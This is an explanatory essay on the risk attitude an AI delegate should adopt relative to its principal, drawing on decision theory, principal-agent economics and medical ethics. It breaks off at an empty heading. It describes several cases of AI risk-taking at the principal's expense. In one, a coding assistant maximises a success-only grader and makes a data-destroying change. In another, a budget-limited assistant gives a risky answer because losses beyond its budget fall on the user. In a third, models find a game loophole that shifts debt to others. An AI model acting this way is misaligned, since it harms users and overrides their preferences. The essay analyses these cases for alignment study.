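# How risk-averse an AI delegate should be relative to its principal

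## What is a risk attitude, and how is it measured?

An AI system that acts for someone must often choose between a safe option and one that is better on average but may go wrong. For example, an assistant booking a dinner might choose between a mediocre restaurant that takes reservations and a much better one that doesn't, where the chance of getting a table is about one in two. Its choice depends on its *risk attitude*, which is how much of the average result it will give up to reduce or increase the spread of possible results. The assistant is the *delegate*, and the person or organization it acts for is the *principal*. Economists call the delegate the agent and have studied human agents extensively. The question is whether a well-meaning AI delegate should take the risks its principal would take, or be more cautious because its errors may be irreversible, shared by many copies or hard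 to detect.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates the restaurant choice with two users, Nate and Kate. Both think the better restaurant is more than twice as good as the other, and both put the chance of getting a table there at 50%. Suppose dinner at the better restaurant is worth 100 to each of them, dinner at the mediocre one 40, and no dinner 0. Trying for the better restaurant is then worth 50 on average. Nate tries for it, but Kate prefers to be safe and books the other. Because they agree about the restaurants and the odds, an assistant that knew only those two things could not tell which booking each of them would want.

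### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

The standard theory of choice under risk is expected utility theory. The chooser gives each possible outcome x a utility u(x), a number for how much she values it, multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the products:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

She then takes the option with the highest sum. If each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last, u is a straight line and she maximises expected dollars, so she is *risk-neutral* about money. If each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last (diminishing marginal utility), u flattens as the amount grows and she is *risk-averse* about money. This means that she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected amount, such as a sure $50 to an even chance of $0 or $100.

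Two quantities measure how risk-averse a person is. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure amount she values as much as the gamble. The *risk premium* is the gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent. It is the most she would give up, on average, to avoid the risk.

If her utility for a sum of money is its square root, $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 10, so the even chance of $0 or $100 has an expected utility of 5. A sure $25 has the same utility, so $25 is her certainty equivalent. The gamble pays $50 on average, so her risk premium is $50 − $25 = $25.

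### The same caution from a different source

A person can arrive at the same $25 without valuing the second $50 less than the first. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Buchak contrasts two people who both prefer a sure $50 to the coin flip. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather guarantee himself something than risk getting nothing. Alice's preference depends on how much she values each outcome, while Bob's depends on the gamble as a whole, particularly how bad its worst case is.

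Buchak's alternative to the standard theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, represents Bob's reason with a separate function, r. To value a gamble with two outcomes, the chooser starts with the utility of the worse outcome and adds the possible gain in utility over it, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that gain. Expected utility is the special case where r(p) = p. A cautious chooser might have r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance of doing better a weight of only 25%. With linear utility, the coin flip is then worth 0 + 0.5² × 100, which is $25 again.

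The calculation extends to any number of outcomes. A gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each step up to the next outcome, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, applies this to a man choosing between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a start-up that may end at utility 1, 4, 6 or 7, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.01. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so the standard theory narrowly favours it. With the same utilities and probabilities, the start-up is worth 3.10 if r(p) = p², so he should clearly prefer the job, and 4.88 if r(p) is the square root of p, so he should clearly prefer the start-up.

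Caution like Bob's, which remains even when each further unit of a good is worth as much as the last, is called *pure risk aversion*. Whether caution sits in u or in r matters for a delegate. If Alice has the square-root utility and Bob the squared weighting, they agree on every gamble that pays either $0 or $100: a chance p of the $100 is worth 100p² dollars to each of them. But suppose both receive another $100 whatever happens, so that the coin decides between $100 and $200. Alice's certainty equivalent is now about $145.70, and her risk premium has fallen from $25 to just over $4. Bob's certainty equivalent is $125, and his premium is still $25. A delegate that had watched Alice gamble only between $0 and $100, and had assumed her caution was like Bob's, would now pay up to $25 of her money to remove a risk that she would pay only about $4 to avoid.

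There is also evidence that a curved utility function cannot fully explain people's attitudes to risk. In the economist Maurice Allais's pair of choices, people first choose between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million. Then they choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people choose the $5 million option in the first case and the certain $1 million in the second. No assignment of utilities fits both answers, because both choices offer the same trade. In each, the option with $5 million adds one percentage point to the chance of getting nothing and replaces a 10% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million. Risk weighting can fit both answers because it can give more weight to the last percentage point before certainty. With r(p) = p², raising a probability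 from 99% to 100% adds more than nine times as much weight as raising it from 10% to 11%.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of attitude r describes. Buchak holds that it is neither a belief nor a desire, and that it measures how a person structures the pursuit of his aims. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, find this hard to accept. Bob would rather hold the sure money than the gamble, and he will hedge and turn down bets to bring that about, as people do with things they desire. This seems right about Bob, and it matters for anyone who acts for him. If his dislike of risk is itself a desire, a delegate that gambles with his money has gone against something he wanted, even when the gamble pays off.

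The usual way of building AI systems cannot accommodate Bob's attitude to risk. Designers write an objective function, which scores how well the system meets its goals, and program or train the system to maximise the expected score. Thoma points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that this implies risk neutrality about the score itself. Such a system can still be cautious with money if the score rises more slowly as the amount of money grows, but it cannot be cautious about how well it meets its goals. Thoma's point depends on reading utility as a real measure of value or goal satisfaction. Many economists use the word for whatever numbers reproduce a person's choices. On that reading, the utility curve can capture some of Bob's caution, though it still cannot fit the Allais choices.

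### A formula a delegate can use

For practical work a single number is convenient, and the usual one comes from the utility function

u(x) = −exp(−αx)

where a larger α means more risk aversion. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome multiplies every utility by the same factor, so it changes no choice and no risk premium. A CARA chooser pays as much to avoid a given gamble when rich as when poor, which is true of Bob in the example above and false of Alice.

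The function earns its popularity when outcomes follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The expected value of exp(−αx) is then exp(−αμ + α²σ²/2). Setting this equal to exp(−αc), for a sure amount c, and solving for c gives the certainty equivalent:

c = μ − (α/2)σ²

The second term is the risk premium, which is half of α times the variance. Suppose a project returns $100 on average with a standard deviation of $20, and α is 0.01 per dollar. The variance is 400, so the premium is $2 and the project is worth a sure $98. If the standard deviation doubles to $40, the premium quadruples to $8. A delegate can rank any set of such options if it has a value for α and estimates of each option's mean and variance, but finding a value for α is difficult.

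### The Holt–Laury price list

Economists mostly infer risk attitudes from choices between lotteries. The best-known instrument comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002), in which subjects made ten choices between a safer lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same for both lotteries and rose from one in ten in the first choice to certainty in the last. In the first choice, the safer lottery is better by $1.17 on average. In the last, the riskier one pays $3.85 for certain and the safer one $2.00, so nearly everybody starts with the safer lottery and ends with the riskier. The experimenters inferred each subject's risk attitude from where they switched.

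The safer lottery's expected payoff is 16 cents higher on the fourth line and 18 cents lower on the fifth, so a risk-neutral subject chooses it four times and then switches. More than four safe choices indicate risk aversion, and fewer than four indicate risk seeking. To give the choices real consequences, Holt and Laury then drew one of the ten lines at random and played the lottery the subject had chosen on that line for real money.

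At these small stakes, 66% of subjects were risk-averse. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes by twenty. When the larger prizes were only hypothetical, 56% of subjects were risk-averse. When the prizes were real cash, 81% were, and 13% made four safe choices, the risk-neutral number. Among the 93 people who faced both versions, 44 were more cautious with real money and 7 were less. A few very expensive sessions went up to ninety times the original stakes. At that level, 6 of 18 subjects chose the safe option on every line except the last, where the risky option no longer carried any chance of the low prize, by then $9. Subjects met the small stakes first, but practice does not seem to explain their added caution. When the small stakes came back at the end of the twentyfold sessions, the average number of safe choices fell from 6.0 to 5.3, about where it had started.

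Most people are risk-averse, and they underestimate how risk-averse they will be when the stakes are large and real. A delegate that learns about its principal by asking hypothetical questions may therefore underestimate the principal's risk aversion. Risk attitudes can also differ between gains and losses. In lottery experiments for cash, Laury found that most subjects were risk-averse over gains but close to neutral over losses.

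The list cannot distinguish Alice from Bob, which matters for delegation. Someone with square-root utility and no risk weighting makes six safe choices, and so does someone with linear utility and r(p) = p². The number of safe choices measures how cautious someone is over these particular prizes, but not whether that caution comes from their utility function or their risk weighting.

Nor does it yield an α that works everywhere. Holt and Laury found that a CARA coefficient of 0.2 predicts five safe choices at the original stakes, close to the average of 5.2 that they observed. At twenty times the stakes the same coefficient predicts nine, and the real average was 6.0. The reason is visible in the formula: payoffs and α enter only as a product, so multiplying the payoffs by twenty has the same effect as multiplying the risk aversion by twenty. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a more general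 result of this kind. Someone who would turn down an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110, however wealthy she was, must by expected utility theory also turn down an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum whatever. Hardly anyone is like that. Holt and Laury got a good fit only with a hybrid function, in which absolute risk aversion falls as the payoffs grow. An assistant that took its α from its user's lunch orders and applied it to her mortgage would be absurdly timid. (Other ways of measuring the attitude often disagree with the price list about the same person.)

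### Caution that is not a risk attitude

Suppose the assistant books the mediocre restaurant. Its user sees only the booking, and a risk attitude is just one of at least three different things that could explain it.

The assistant may be acting on Kate's attitude. With her utilities and r(p) = p², the 50% chance of the better dinner is worth 25, and the sure dinner is worth 40.

Or the delegate may doubt the 50% estimate. If it thinks the chance of a table is nearer 35%, the better restaurant is worth 35 on average, and even a risk-neutral delegate books the other. That is a belief about queues, which better information could change. Doubt can also affect a choice without changing the estimate. Stefánsson and Bradley describe two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Most people are equally confident of heads on either coin,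 yet they will pay more for a $10 bet on the fair one. This preference for known chances is *ambiguity aversion*. It differs from risk aversion in Buchak's theory, which values both bets equally. An AI delegate will often face choices like the bet on the second coin, because it isn't given the odds. A test can separate belief from attitude by recording both, as *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) does by modelling how a system gets from the risk it perceives to its decision.

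The third explanation is that the assistant has counted something the user forgot. Perhaps she is bringing an important client, and being left without a table would be an embarrassment worth −50 instead of 0. The better restaurant is then worth 25 on average, and the safe booking wins without any risk aversion. Stefánsson and Bradley retell a similar story from the philosopher Bengt Hansson. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of, and refuses to swap it for an even chance of no copies or three. A decision analyst concludes that he is risk-averse. The gambler disagrees, saying he has trained himself to be risk-neutral. He refuses the swap because a second and third copy are worth almost nothing to him, so he would be risking a book he values for almost no gain.

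The gambler's reply applies to much of what people call caution in AI systems. Consider an assistant that could delete some old files to save its principal $100, with a 1% chance that the files turn out to be needed and that losing them costs $50,000. Deleting them loses about $400 on average, which is enough reason to refuse. A delegate that also applied a risk premium for the danger of losing files would need a further reason, or it might count the same harm twice, once in the outcomes and again in its risk attitude. The three explanations also call for different remedies when a delegate seems too timid or too bold. If its risk attitude is wrong, it needs to learn more about the principal. If it is unsure of the odds, it needs better evidence, and if it has missed a consequence, it needs a fuller list of what could happen.

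### Whose stakes?

A delegate may also have one attitude towards its own gains and apply another to its principal's. A fund manager may keep all her savings in government bonds while running an aggressive fund for clients who asked for one, and her answers on a price list that paid her in cash would be a poor guide to how she runs the fund. The same applies to an AI system, so far as anything counts as a gain to it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave language models choices in the style of Holt and Laury and varied whether the payoff went to a human user, another model, or the model itself. Results on such tests vary. Mikaelson and colleagues found most of the newest models near risk neutrality, while *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports risk aversion in every model it covers. When a test names no beneficiary,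 it is unclear which of the two attitudes the answers reveal.

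## What does principal-agent theory say about whose risk attitude should govern?

Principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about people who act for others, mostly treats an agent's risk aversion as an expense. A company with many salespeople is hardly affected by one person's bad month, but each salesperson lives on a single income. If her pay depends on her sales, it depends on luck as well as effort, so she will take the job only if it pays enough on average to make up for the uncertainty. Holmström's Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), points out that the principal therefore pays for the agent's risk. A flat wage would remove that cost, but also her financial reason to work hard.

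### The best share for a risk-averse agent

The usual model of this trade-off goes back to Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*. An agent puts in effort e, which produces an output of e + ε, where the noise ε follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The principal can see the output but not the effort, and pays a fixed sum a plus a share b of the output. Effort costs the agent ½ce², so c measures how quickly each extra unit of effort becomes more costly. The agent has constant absolute risk aversion with coefficient r, which plays the part of α in the certainty-equivalent formula. Her pay has variance b²σ², so the job is worth this sure amount to her:

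a + be − ½ce² − ½rb²σ²

She raises her effort until one more unit costs her as much as it earns, which happens when ce = b, or e = b/c. The fixed sum a only moves money between the two parties. The principal therefore does best by choosing the b that makes their combined gain largest, and then setting a just high enough for the agent to accept. The combined gain is the expected output minus the cost of effort and the risk premium. With b/c in place of e, that is

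b/c − b²/(2c) − ½rb²σ²

It is largest where its derivative, 1/c − b/c − rbσ², equals zero, which gives

b = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

If r = 2 and c = σ² = 1, the agent should get one third of the output. She then puts in an effort of 1/3, and the combined gain is 1/6. A risk-neutral agent, with r = 0, should get all of the output. She would put in an effort of 1, and the combined gain would be 1/2. The agent's risk aversion therefore reduces the combined gain by two thirds, partly through the risk premium but mostly because she works less. Giving the risk-averse agent all of the output would be worse. She would work as hard as the risk-neutral agent, but her risk premium would be 1 and the combined gain would be −1/2.

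A linear contract also gives the agent no reason to shift results between periods. A salesperson with a bonus for reaching a monthly target can push sales into the next month once she has reached it or can see that she will miss it. With a constant share, the next sale always earns her the same amount, so she gains nothing by moving it. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that, under their assumptions, a linear contract is best for an agent who can watch the results come in and adjust.

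### A delegate that needs no pay

This trade-off mostly disappears for an AI delegate with no wealth and no cost of effort. If the agent is risk-neutral (r = 0), the formula gives it the whole output, which in practice means the principal sells it the project for a fixed fee. An AI with no money could neither pay the fee nor cover a loss, but it may not need a share at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) note in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that if the agent already has the principal's objective, the principal can get the best possible result by giving it no share of the output (b = 0). The delegate then bears no risk and needs no compensation for it. The principal bears the whole outcome, so on this theory the delegate has no reason to use any risk attitude except the principal's. The contract formula does not help with the hard part, which is giving the delegate the principal's objective.

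Computing costs can act as a cost of effort for an AI agent. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models an agent that chooses a language model and a number of tokens (the units of text a model processes), pays for the tokens itself, and receives a share of the answer's value. The agent is risk-neutral, yet the principal does best by offering a share below 1. When only one language model is available, the best share is √τ, where τ is the smallest share at which the agent would spend any tokens. If τ is 0.04, the principal should offer 20%, and the agent stops at 80% of the quality the model could reach. The principal accepts the lower quality because the agent pays no upfront fee, so a share of 1 would leave the principal with nothing. Changing the agent's risk aversion would not fix the problem, which arises because the agent pays for the tokens.

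### Sharing rules that align risk attitudes

Harris and Raviv (1979) distinguish two sources of conflict between principal and agent. The agent may want to work less, or the two may have different attitudes to risk. An AI that does not mind work can still differ from its principal in its attitude to risk. The economists Robert Wilson and Stephen Ross asked whether dividing the payoff in the right way could make the agent rank every gamble as the principal does.

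Let w be the total payoff, f(w) the agent's fee, U the principal's utility function and G the agent's. Ross (1973) gives the condition that Wilson had proposed. For some positive k and some constant m,

U(w − f) = kG(f) + m

Two utility functions that differ only by a positive multiple and a constant rank all gambles alike, so an agent with this fee always chooses what the principal would choose. An oddly curved fee can often meet the condition, but it may put the risk on the party less able to bear it. Ross therefore also required the division to be efficient, so that no other division would make one party better off without hurting the other.

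Together the two requirements make the fee a linear function of the payoff. Efficiency means that U′ = λG′ at every payoff, for some constant λ. Differentiating the first condition gives U′(1 − f′) = kG′f′. Dividing one equation by the other gives λ(1 − f′) = kf′, so the agent's share of an extra dollar, f′, is the same at every payoff. Ross showed that two people can have such a fee only if each person's *risk tolerance*, which is 1 divided by their absolute risk aversion, is a linear function of wealth, with the same slope for both.

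Two people with constant absolute risk aversion qualify, because both slopes are zero. Suppose the principal's coefficient of risk aversion, α, is 0.01 per dollar and the agent's is 0.03. Their risk tolerances are $100 and about $33, and the efficient rule divides each payoff in that ratio, three quarters to the principal and one quarter to the agent. The agent bears a quarter of every risk, so her coefficient for the total payoff is 0.03 × ¼ = 0.0075. The principal's is 0.01 × ¾, which is also 0.0075.

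Suppose the agent must choose between a sure $97 and a project that returns $100 on average with a standard deviation of $20. If all the money were hers, the project would be worth only $94 to her and she would take the $97. With a quarter share, the sure option pays her $24.25 and the project is worth about $24.63, so she takes the project, as the principal would wish. Because each bears only part of the risk, both act on a lower coefficient of risk aversion than either would have alone, so the attitude that governs is neither the agent's nor the principal's.

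Such a rule is often unavailable. Someone with logarithmic utility has a risk tolerance equal to her wealth, while someone with square-root utility has one equal to twice her wealth. Because their risk tolerances rise with wealth at different rates, no efficient fee can align them. Disagreement about the odds adds a further complication. Wilson had studied *syndicates*, groups that share a risky payoff and choose as if they were one person. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected his main result by showing that when members hold different beliefs, linear contracts are sufficient but not necessary for a syndicate to exist.

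Still, a fixed share of the payoff is a good starting point when judgement matters more than hard work. Peter Diamond proved in a simple model that the best payment schedule becomes closer to linear as the cost of effort shrinks relative to the payoffs. As the principal becomes closer to risk-neutral, the agent's efficient share falls towards zero. An agent on a flat wage, much like an unpaid AI, has no financial reason to prefer one gamble to another, so she may as well follow the principal's instructions.

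### Bonuses with no downside

Real contracts often give the agent a share of the gains and none of the losses, which economists call *limited liability*. Suppose a manager receives 10% of any profit and nothing if there is a loss. She can choose a project that earns a sure $100,000 or one that is equally likely to make or lose $300,000. The safe project pays her $10,000 and the gamble pays her $15,000 on average, so a risk-neutral manager would choose the gamble. After paying her, the principal would keep $90,000 from the safe project but lose $15,000 on average from the gamble.

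In this case, a manager with square-root utility and no other income would choose the safe project, so her own caution would protect the principal. But if the gamble could make or lose $500,000, she would take it, because the extra loss would fall entirely on the principal.

*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* considers an agent who can make output riskier at no cost, without changing its average. She will add risk wherever her utility curves upwards as output rises, so the principal has to offer pay that prevents this. If the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, the principal's most profitable contract is linear.

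The scores that developers use to train an AI can, like the manager's bonus, reward success without penalising losses. Suppose a coding assistant is stuck on a task and can either stop and say so or try a risky change to a database. The change has a 20% chance of solving the problem, which would be worth $100 to the user, and a 10% chance of destroying data worth $1,000. Trying it loses the user $80 on average. But if the grader gives 1 for a solved task and 0 for anything else, the attempt scores 0.2 on average and stopping scores 0. An assistant that maximises this score makes the change, though even a risk-neutral user would want it to stop.

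An incentive can also encourage risk by leaving out work that is hard to measure. Holmström's example is the oil company BP, which pushed its exploration arm to be more aggressive before the spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Successful exploration is easy to measure, while a slightly late repair to a backup system can look harmless. In Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, a homeowner wants a builder to be punctual, which is measurable, and to show care and attention to detail, which are not. Any bonus for punctuality draws the builder's attention away from careful work. If careful work is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage, even when the builder is risk-neutral.

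### Agents that can be cut off

An AI can have limited liability without receiving any pay. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent with a budget, which could be money or a user's patience. Each outcome raises or lowers the budget, and the agent must stop when it runs out. The agent is risk-neutral and maximizes the sum of its rewards. But it cannot lose more than it has, so with a budget of B it counts an outcome worth R as max(−B, R). The value of an action is the average of these clipped rewards, plus the rewards the agent expects to earn later if it survives. Clipping makes the agent take more risk because it ignores any loss beyond its budget, but the prospect of later rewards makes it more cautious, since it would forfeit them by running out.

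Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that is answering a question and will lose the user's attention if satisfaction falls to zero. It has three options. With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant and a user who bears the full loss would rank them differently:

| Action | Possible outcomes | Average for the user | Average for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
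| Give a moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant chooses the extreme answer, although the moderate one is better for the user. With many rounds left, the same assistant becomes too cautious. It repeatedly asks for more detail to build the user's trust, and gives the moderate answer only when its budget is large enough. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with a sufficiently large budget is risk-neutral. With a small budget, it tends to take risks near the end and avoid them when the end is far off.

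The principal can discourage the risky answer by making a safe alternative more attractive. In the example, a bonus of more than 8 for asking for detail would be enough. Jarne Ornia and colleagues can guarantee such a remedy only when the agent has two actions with no possible outcomes in common. The principal can also lengthen the horizon over which the agent plans. In the example, the assistant stops choosing the risky answer at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. Penalising the bad outcome more heavily doesn't work, because the assistant counts both −100 and −1,000,000 as −10.

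They also tried a simpler game on five language models from 2024 and 2025. The player starts with $1 and each round chooses between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a golden coin that is equally likely to win or lose $10. The game stops if the money runs out. Over three rounds, a player who doesn't have to pay any debt should start with the golden coin, which gives an average final balance of about $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with silver. A player who does have to pay would gain only 25 cents on average from the same strategy, compared with a certain gain of $3 from always choosing silver.

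All three reasoning models chose the golden coin when told they had plenty of time to think. The two other models chose silver, and so did the reasoning models when told to answer quickly. Over ten rounds, all five chose silver. This demonstration used only a handful of prompts, and the models were told to seek the highest expected returns but not who would cover a debt. It is better evidence that the models could find the loophole than that they would use it against someone they were working for. But finding it took only reasoning, and current models reason much better than those did.

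The agent and the principal disagreed because some of the losses fell only on the principal. Both had risk-neutral objectives, so the agent's risk attitude was not the problem. A designer who copied the principal's utility function perfectly but left the cut-off on the agent's losses in place would get the same behaviour.

### When the best delegate is not a copy

In some settings, a principal gains from having a delegate unlike itself, because other people respond to who the delegate is.

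The economist Kenneth Rogoff gave the best-known example in 1985. A government wants low inflation but also wants to push employment above its normal level. It can do this by creating unexpected inflation after workers and firms have agreed on wages. Workers and firms anticipate this and agree on higher wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra employment. Rogoff proposed giving control of monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

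A simple example shows why a central banker should be more conservative than society, but only up to a point. Suppose society's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between output and a target one unit above normal, and that random shocks to output have a variance of 1. A banker who shares society's preferences produces average inflation of 1 and an average loss of 2.5. A banker who gives inflation three times the weight cuts average inflation to 1/3 and the average loss to about 1.74. A banker who cares only about inflation eliminates it but does nothing to soften the shocks, so the average loss rises to 2. Conservatism here is about how much inflation matters relative to output, which isn't risk aversion in the strict sense, but the argument carries over to risk attitudes.

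Bargaining is one case where the risk attitude itself matters. Two people must agree on how to split $100 and get nothing if they fail. John Nash's solution is the split that maximises the product of their utilities. If one person has linear utility and the other, who is risk-averse, has square-root utility, the product is (100 − x)√x, where x is the risk-averse person's share in dollars. This is largest when x is about 33.3, so the risk-averse person gets a third. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under Nash's solution, one party's risk aversion works to the other's advantage whenever the possible agreements are riskless.

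The risk-averse person gets less because they will accept less risk of losing the deal. At an even split, the person with linear utility would run about a 2% risk of losing the deal to get one more dollar. The risk-averse person would run only about a 1% risk to keep that dollar, and so gives way. When the risk-averse person's share has fallen to $33.30, both would run a risk of about 1.5%, so neither gives way further. If the risk-averse person sends a risk-neutral delegate instead, the product of the two sides' utilities becomes x(100 − x), and the delegate brings back $50.

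Either side in a negotiation can gain by sending a less risk-averse delegate. Two people with square-root utility who bargain over $100 would split it evenly. If only one of them sends a risk-neutral delegate, that person gets two thirds, but if both do, each gets $50 again. However, Roth and Rothblum showed that risk aversion can help a bargainer when an agreement may turn out worse than no deal.

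The advantage depends on two conditions. First, the other side must be able to observe the delegate's attitude, because it has no reason to concede more if it believes it is facing a cautious person's ordinary representative. Second, the principal must be committed to the instructions and unable to change them when the talks are about to fail. If the delegate can ask for new instructions, the other side is still bargaining with the cautious principal. A central bank meets both conditions fairly well, since the banker's views are public and the law can make dismissal difficult. An AI negotiator whose user can overrule it at any moment fails the second, and there are good safety reasons to let users keep that power. Even where both conditions hold, they justify a different attitude only in dealings with people who will respond to it, so an assistant choosing a pension fund for its user gains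 nothing by being bolder than she is.

### Delegating to a better-informed AI

A principal may also accept a delegate with the wrong risk attitude because it knows more than she does. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, analyse this choice in terms of how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its *reach*, the range of options open to it.

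In one of their examples, a principal may open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, and she cares only about the average, so she leaves it closed. An expert can look into another box first and rule out one of the four amounts. An expert who shares the principal's preferences would open the box only after ruling out the −$400, and delegating to this expert would be worth about $29 to the principal.

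Herrmann and colleagues instead give the expert a utility of √x for gains and −√|x| for losses. They call this risk-averse, but it shrinks large losses as well as large gains. After ruling out the $25, this expert opens the box even though this loses $25 on average. Delegating is still worth about $23 to the principal, so the expert's information is worth more than the mismatch costs her. They then add a $50 fee and conclude that she should still delegate. This seems wrong for someone who cares only about average money, because the fee is more than twice what she gains.

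Better information does not always compensate for misalignment. In another example, the principal would make $2.00 on average by opening a box that holds −$5, $3 or $8. An expert who shares her preferences and can rule out one of the amounts would make her about $2.33 on average. But if the expert overvalues every payoff by $4 half the time and undervalues it by $3 the other half, delegating brings her only about $1.92, and she should decide for herself. An AI's reach can make delegation more or less worthwhile, since the AI may have access to better opportunities than the principal has, or to more dangerous ones.

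These calculations all concern a particular kind of decision, but Herrmann and colleagues show that the requirements are much stricter for a principal who wants to delegate every decision she might face. If she would strictly prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the AI believes and values, the AI must prefer it too. A delegate with a different risk attitude fails this test, because one of them would accept some gamble that the other would refuse. The theorem assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, so it does not cover people with pure risk aversion, though it is hard to see why mismatches would matter less for them.

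Using a general-purpose assistant is close to delegating every decision. But a user who delegates only restaurant bookings may be better off with a tool that has good enough information about queues, even if it is slightly less risk-averse than she is.

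## Should a delegate copy its principal's risk attitude or err on the side of safety?

In principal-agent theory, an unpaid delegate has no reason to use any risk attitude but its principal's. But the theory assumes that the delegate's job is to serve the principal's preferences, and moral philosophers ask whether people who choose for others owe them that. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, gives the example of a patient with a life-threatening condition and two possible treatments. The first will certainly shorten her life by two years. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise won't shorten it at all, so the expected loss is 1.8 years. Suppose she values every year of life equally but would still choose the first treatment, because she doesn't want to risk losing 18 years. If she can't make the choice herself, which treatment should someone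 who knows all this choose for her?

Thoma distinguishes three answers. On the *deferential* view, the chooser should do what the patient would have done, which is to take the certain loss. On the *permissive* view, the chooser may use any reasonable risk attitude, including his own, so either treatment is acceptable. On the *required* view, there is one correct attitude for choosing on behalf of others, whatever the patient or the chooser prefers. If that attitude is risk neutrality, the chooser should take the gamble. Health economists often choose in this risk-neutral way. They measure how much people value different states of health, using questions that don't involve risk, and then recommend whatever maximises the expected total.

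Intuition doesn't settle the matter. Buchak thinks it obvious that if we know someone's risk attitude, we must defer to it when choosing for them. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than those people, even when rational and fully informed, would choose for themselves.

Two arguments support deference. First, a person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are in her interest, so the certain loss is better for the cautious patient, and the gamble would be better for a bolder one. Second, respecting her autonomy means doing what she would have chosen. Medicine already gives great weight to patients' interests and choices. Nicholas Makins argued in 2023 that doctors should therefore consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes, as Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks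 when treating risk seeking patients* explains.

Bovens appeals instead to the responsibility that people feel when they choose for others. A doctor may be unwilling to be responsible for a disaster, even if her patient would have accepted the risk. Thoma replies that if this responsibility lets the doctor choose the risk attitude, it is unclear why she may be more cautious than her patient but not bolder.

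Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that the developers of an AI delegate share responsibility for what it does, so their own attitudes to risk should count for something. Human professionals have some freedom to act on their own attitudes to risk. A doctor need not order every test that a very anxious patient wants. A financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but he doesn't have to help. This seems a good argument for letting a delegate decline some tasks, but a weaker one for letting it accept a task and then quietly carry it out with a risk attitude other than its principal's.

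### Do people value their caution for itself?

Suppose the chooser gives Thoma's cautious patient the risky treatment, and by luck she loses no years. Has she been deprived of anything she wanted?

Thoma argues that the case for deferring to a principal's risk attitude depends largely on whether that attitude is itself a desire, as Stefánsson and Bradley hold, or only a strategy for getting other things the principal wants, such as years of life, as Buchak holds.

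If people value chances for their own sake, then every familiar reason for respecting what they want also applies to their attitudes to risk. If a good life consists in getting what one wants, the patient's desire not to gamble is one of the wants that count. Respect for autonomy likewise gives no reason to follow her views about years of life but override her views about chances.

If caution is only a strategy, the argument from the patient's good mostly fails, because a delegate who gambles sensibly with the patient's years of life is still pursuing what she cares about, only in a different way. The argument from autonomy might still hold, but Thoma doubts that every habit of choice deserves respect. Someone choosing between two identical heads of lettuce may always take the one on the left, but handing her the one on the right wouldn't wrong her. A risk attitude may matter more than that,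 since it could be part of a person's character or a settled resolution about how to live. Even then, she may not want her delegate to share it, as when a timid person hires a bold lawyer because she is timid.

Real people probably have both kinds of caution, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The timid client's case suggests that the designer of an AI assistant can solve part of the problem without waiting for philosophers to agree. The amount of risk the client wants taken on her behalf matters most, and she can often simply state it. Thoma notes that someone who agrees to act as a proxy and receives instructions seems to take on an obligation to follow them. That obligation doesn't depend on why the client gave the instructions.

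Deference can also be ambiguous when the principal's attitude is well known. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an investor who is risk-averse about each investment and also about how much money she will have at retirement. If her adviser makes the safe choice every time, she will almost certainly end up with much less than she would have with a riskier portfolio. The rule "do as she would do" doesn't determine which of her two attitudes the adviser should follow.

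### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

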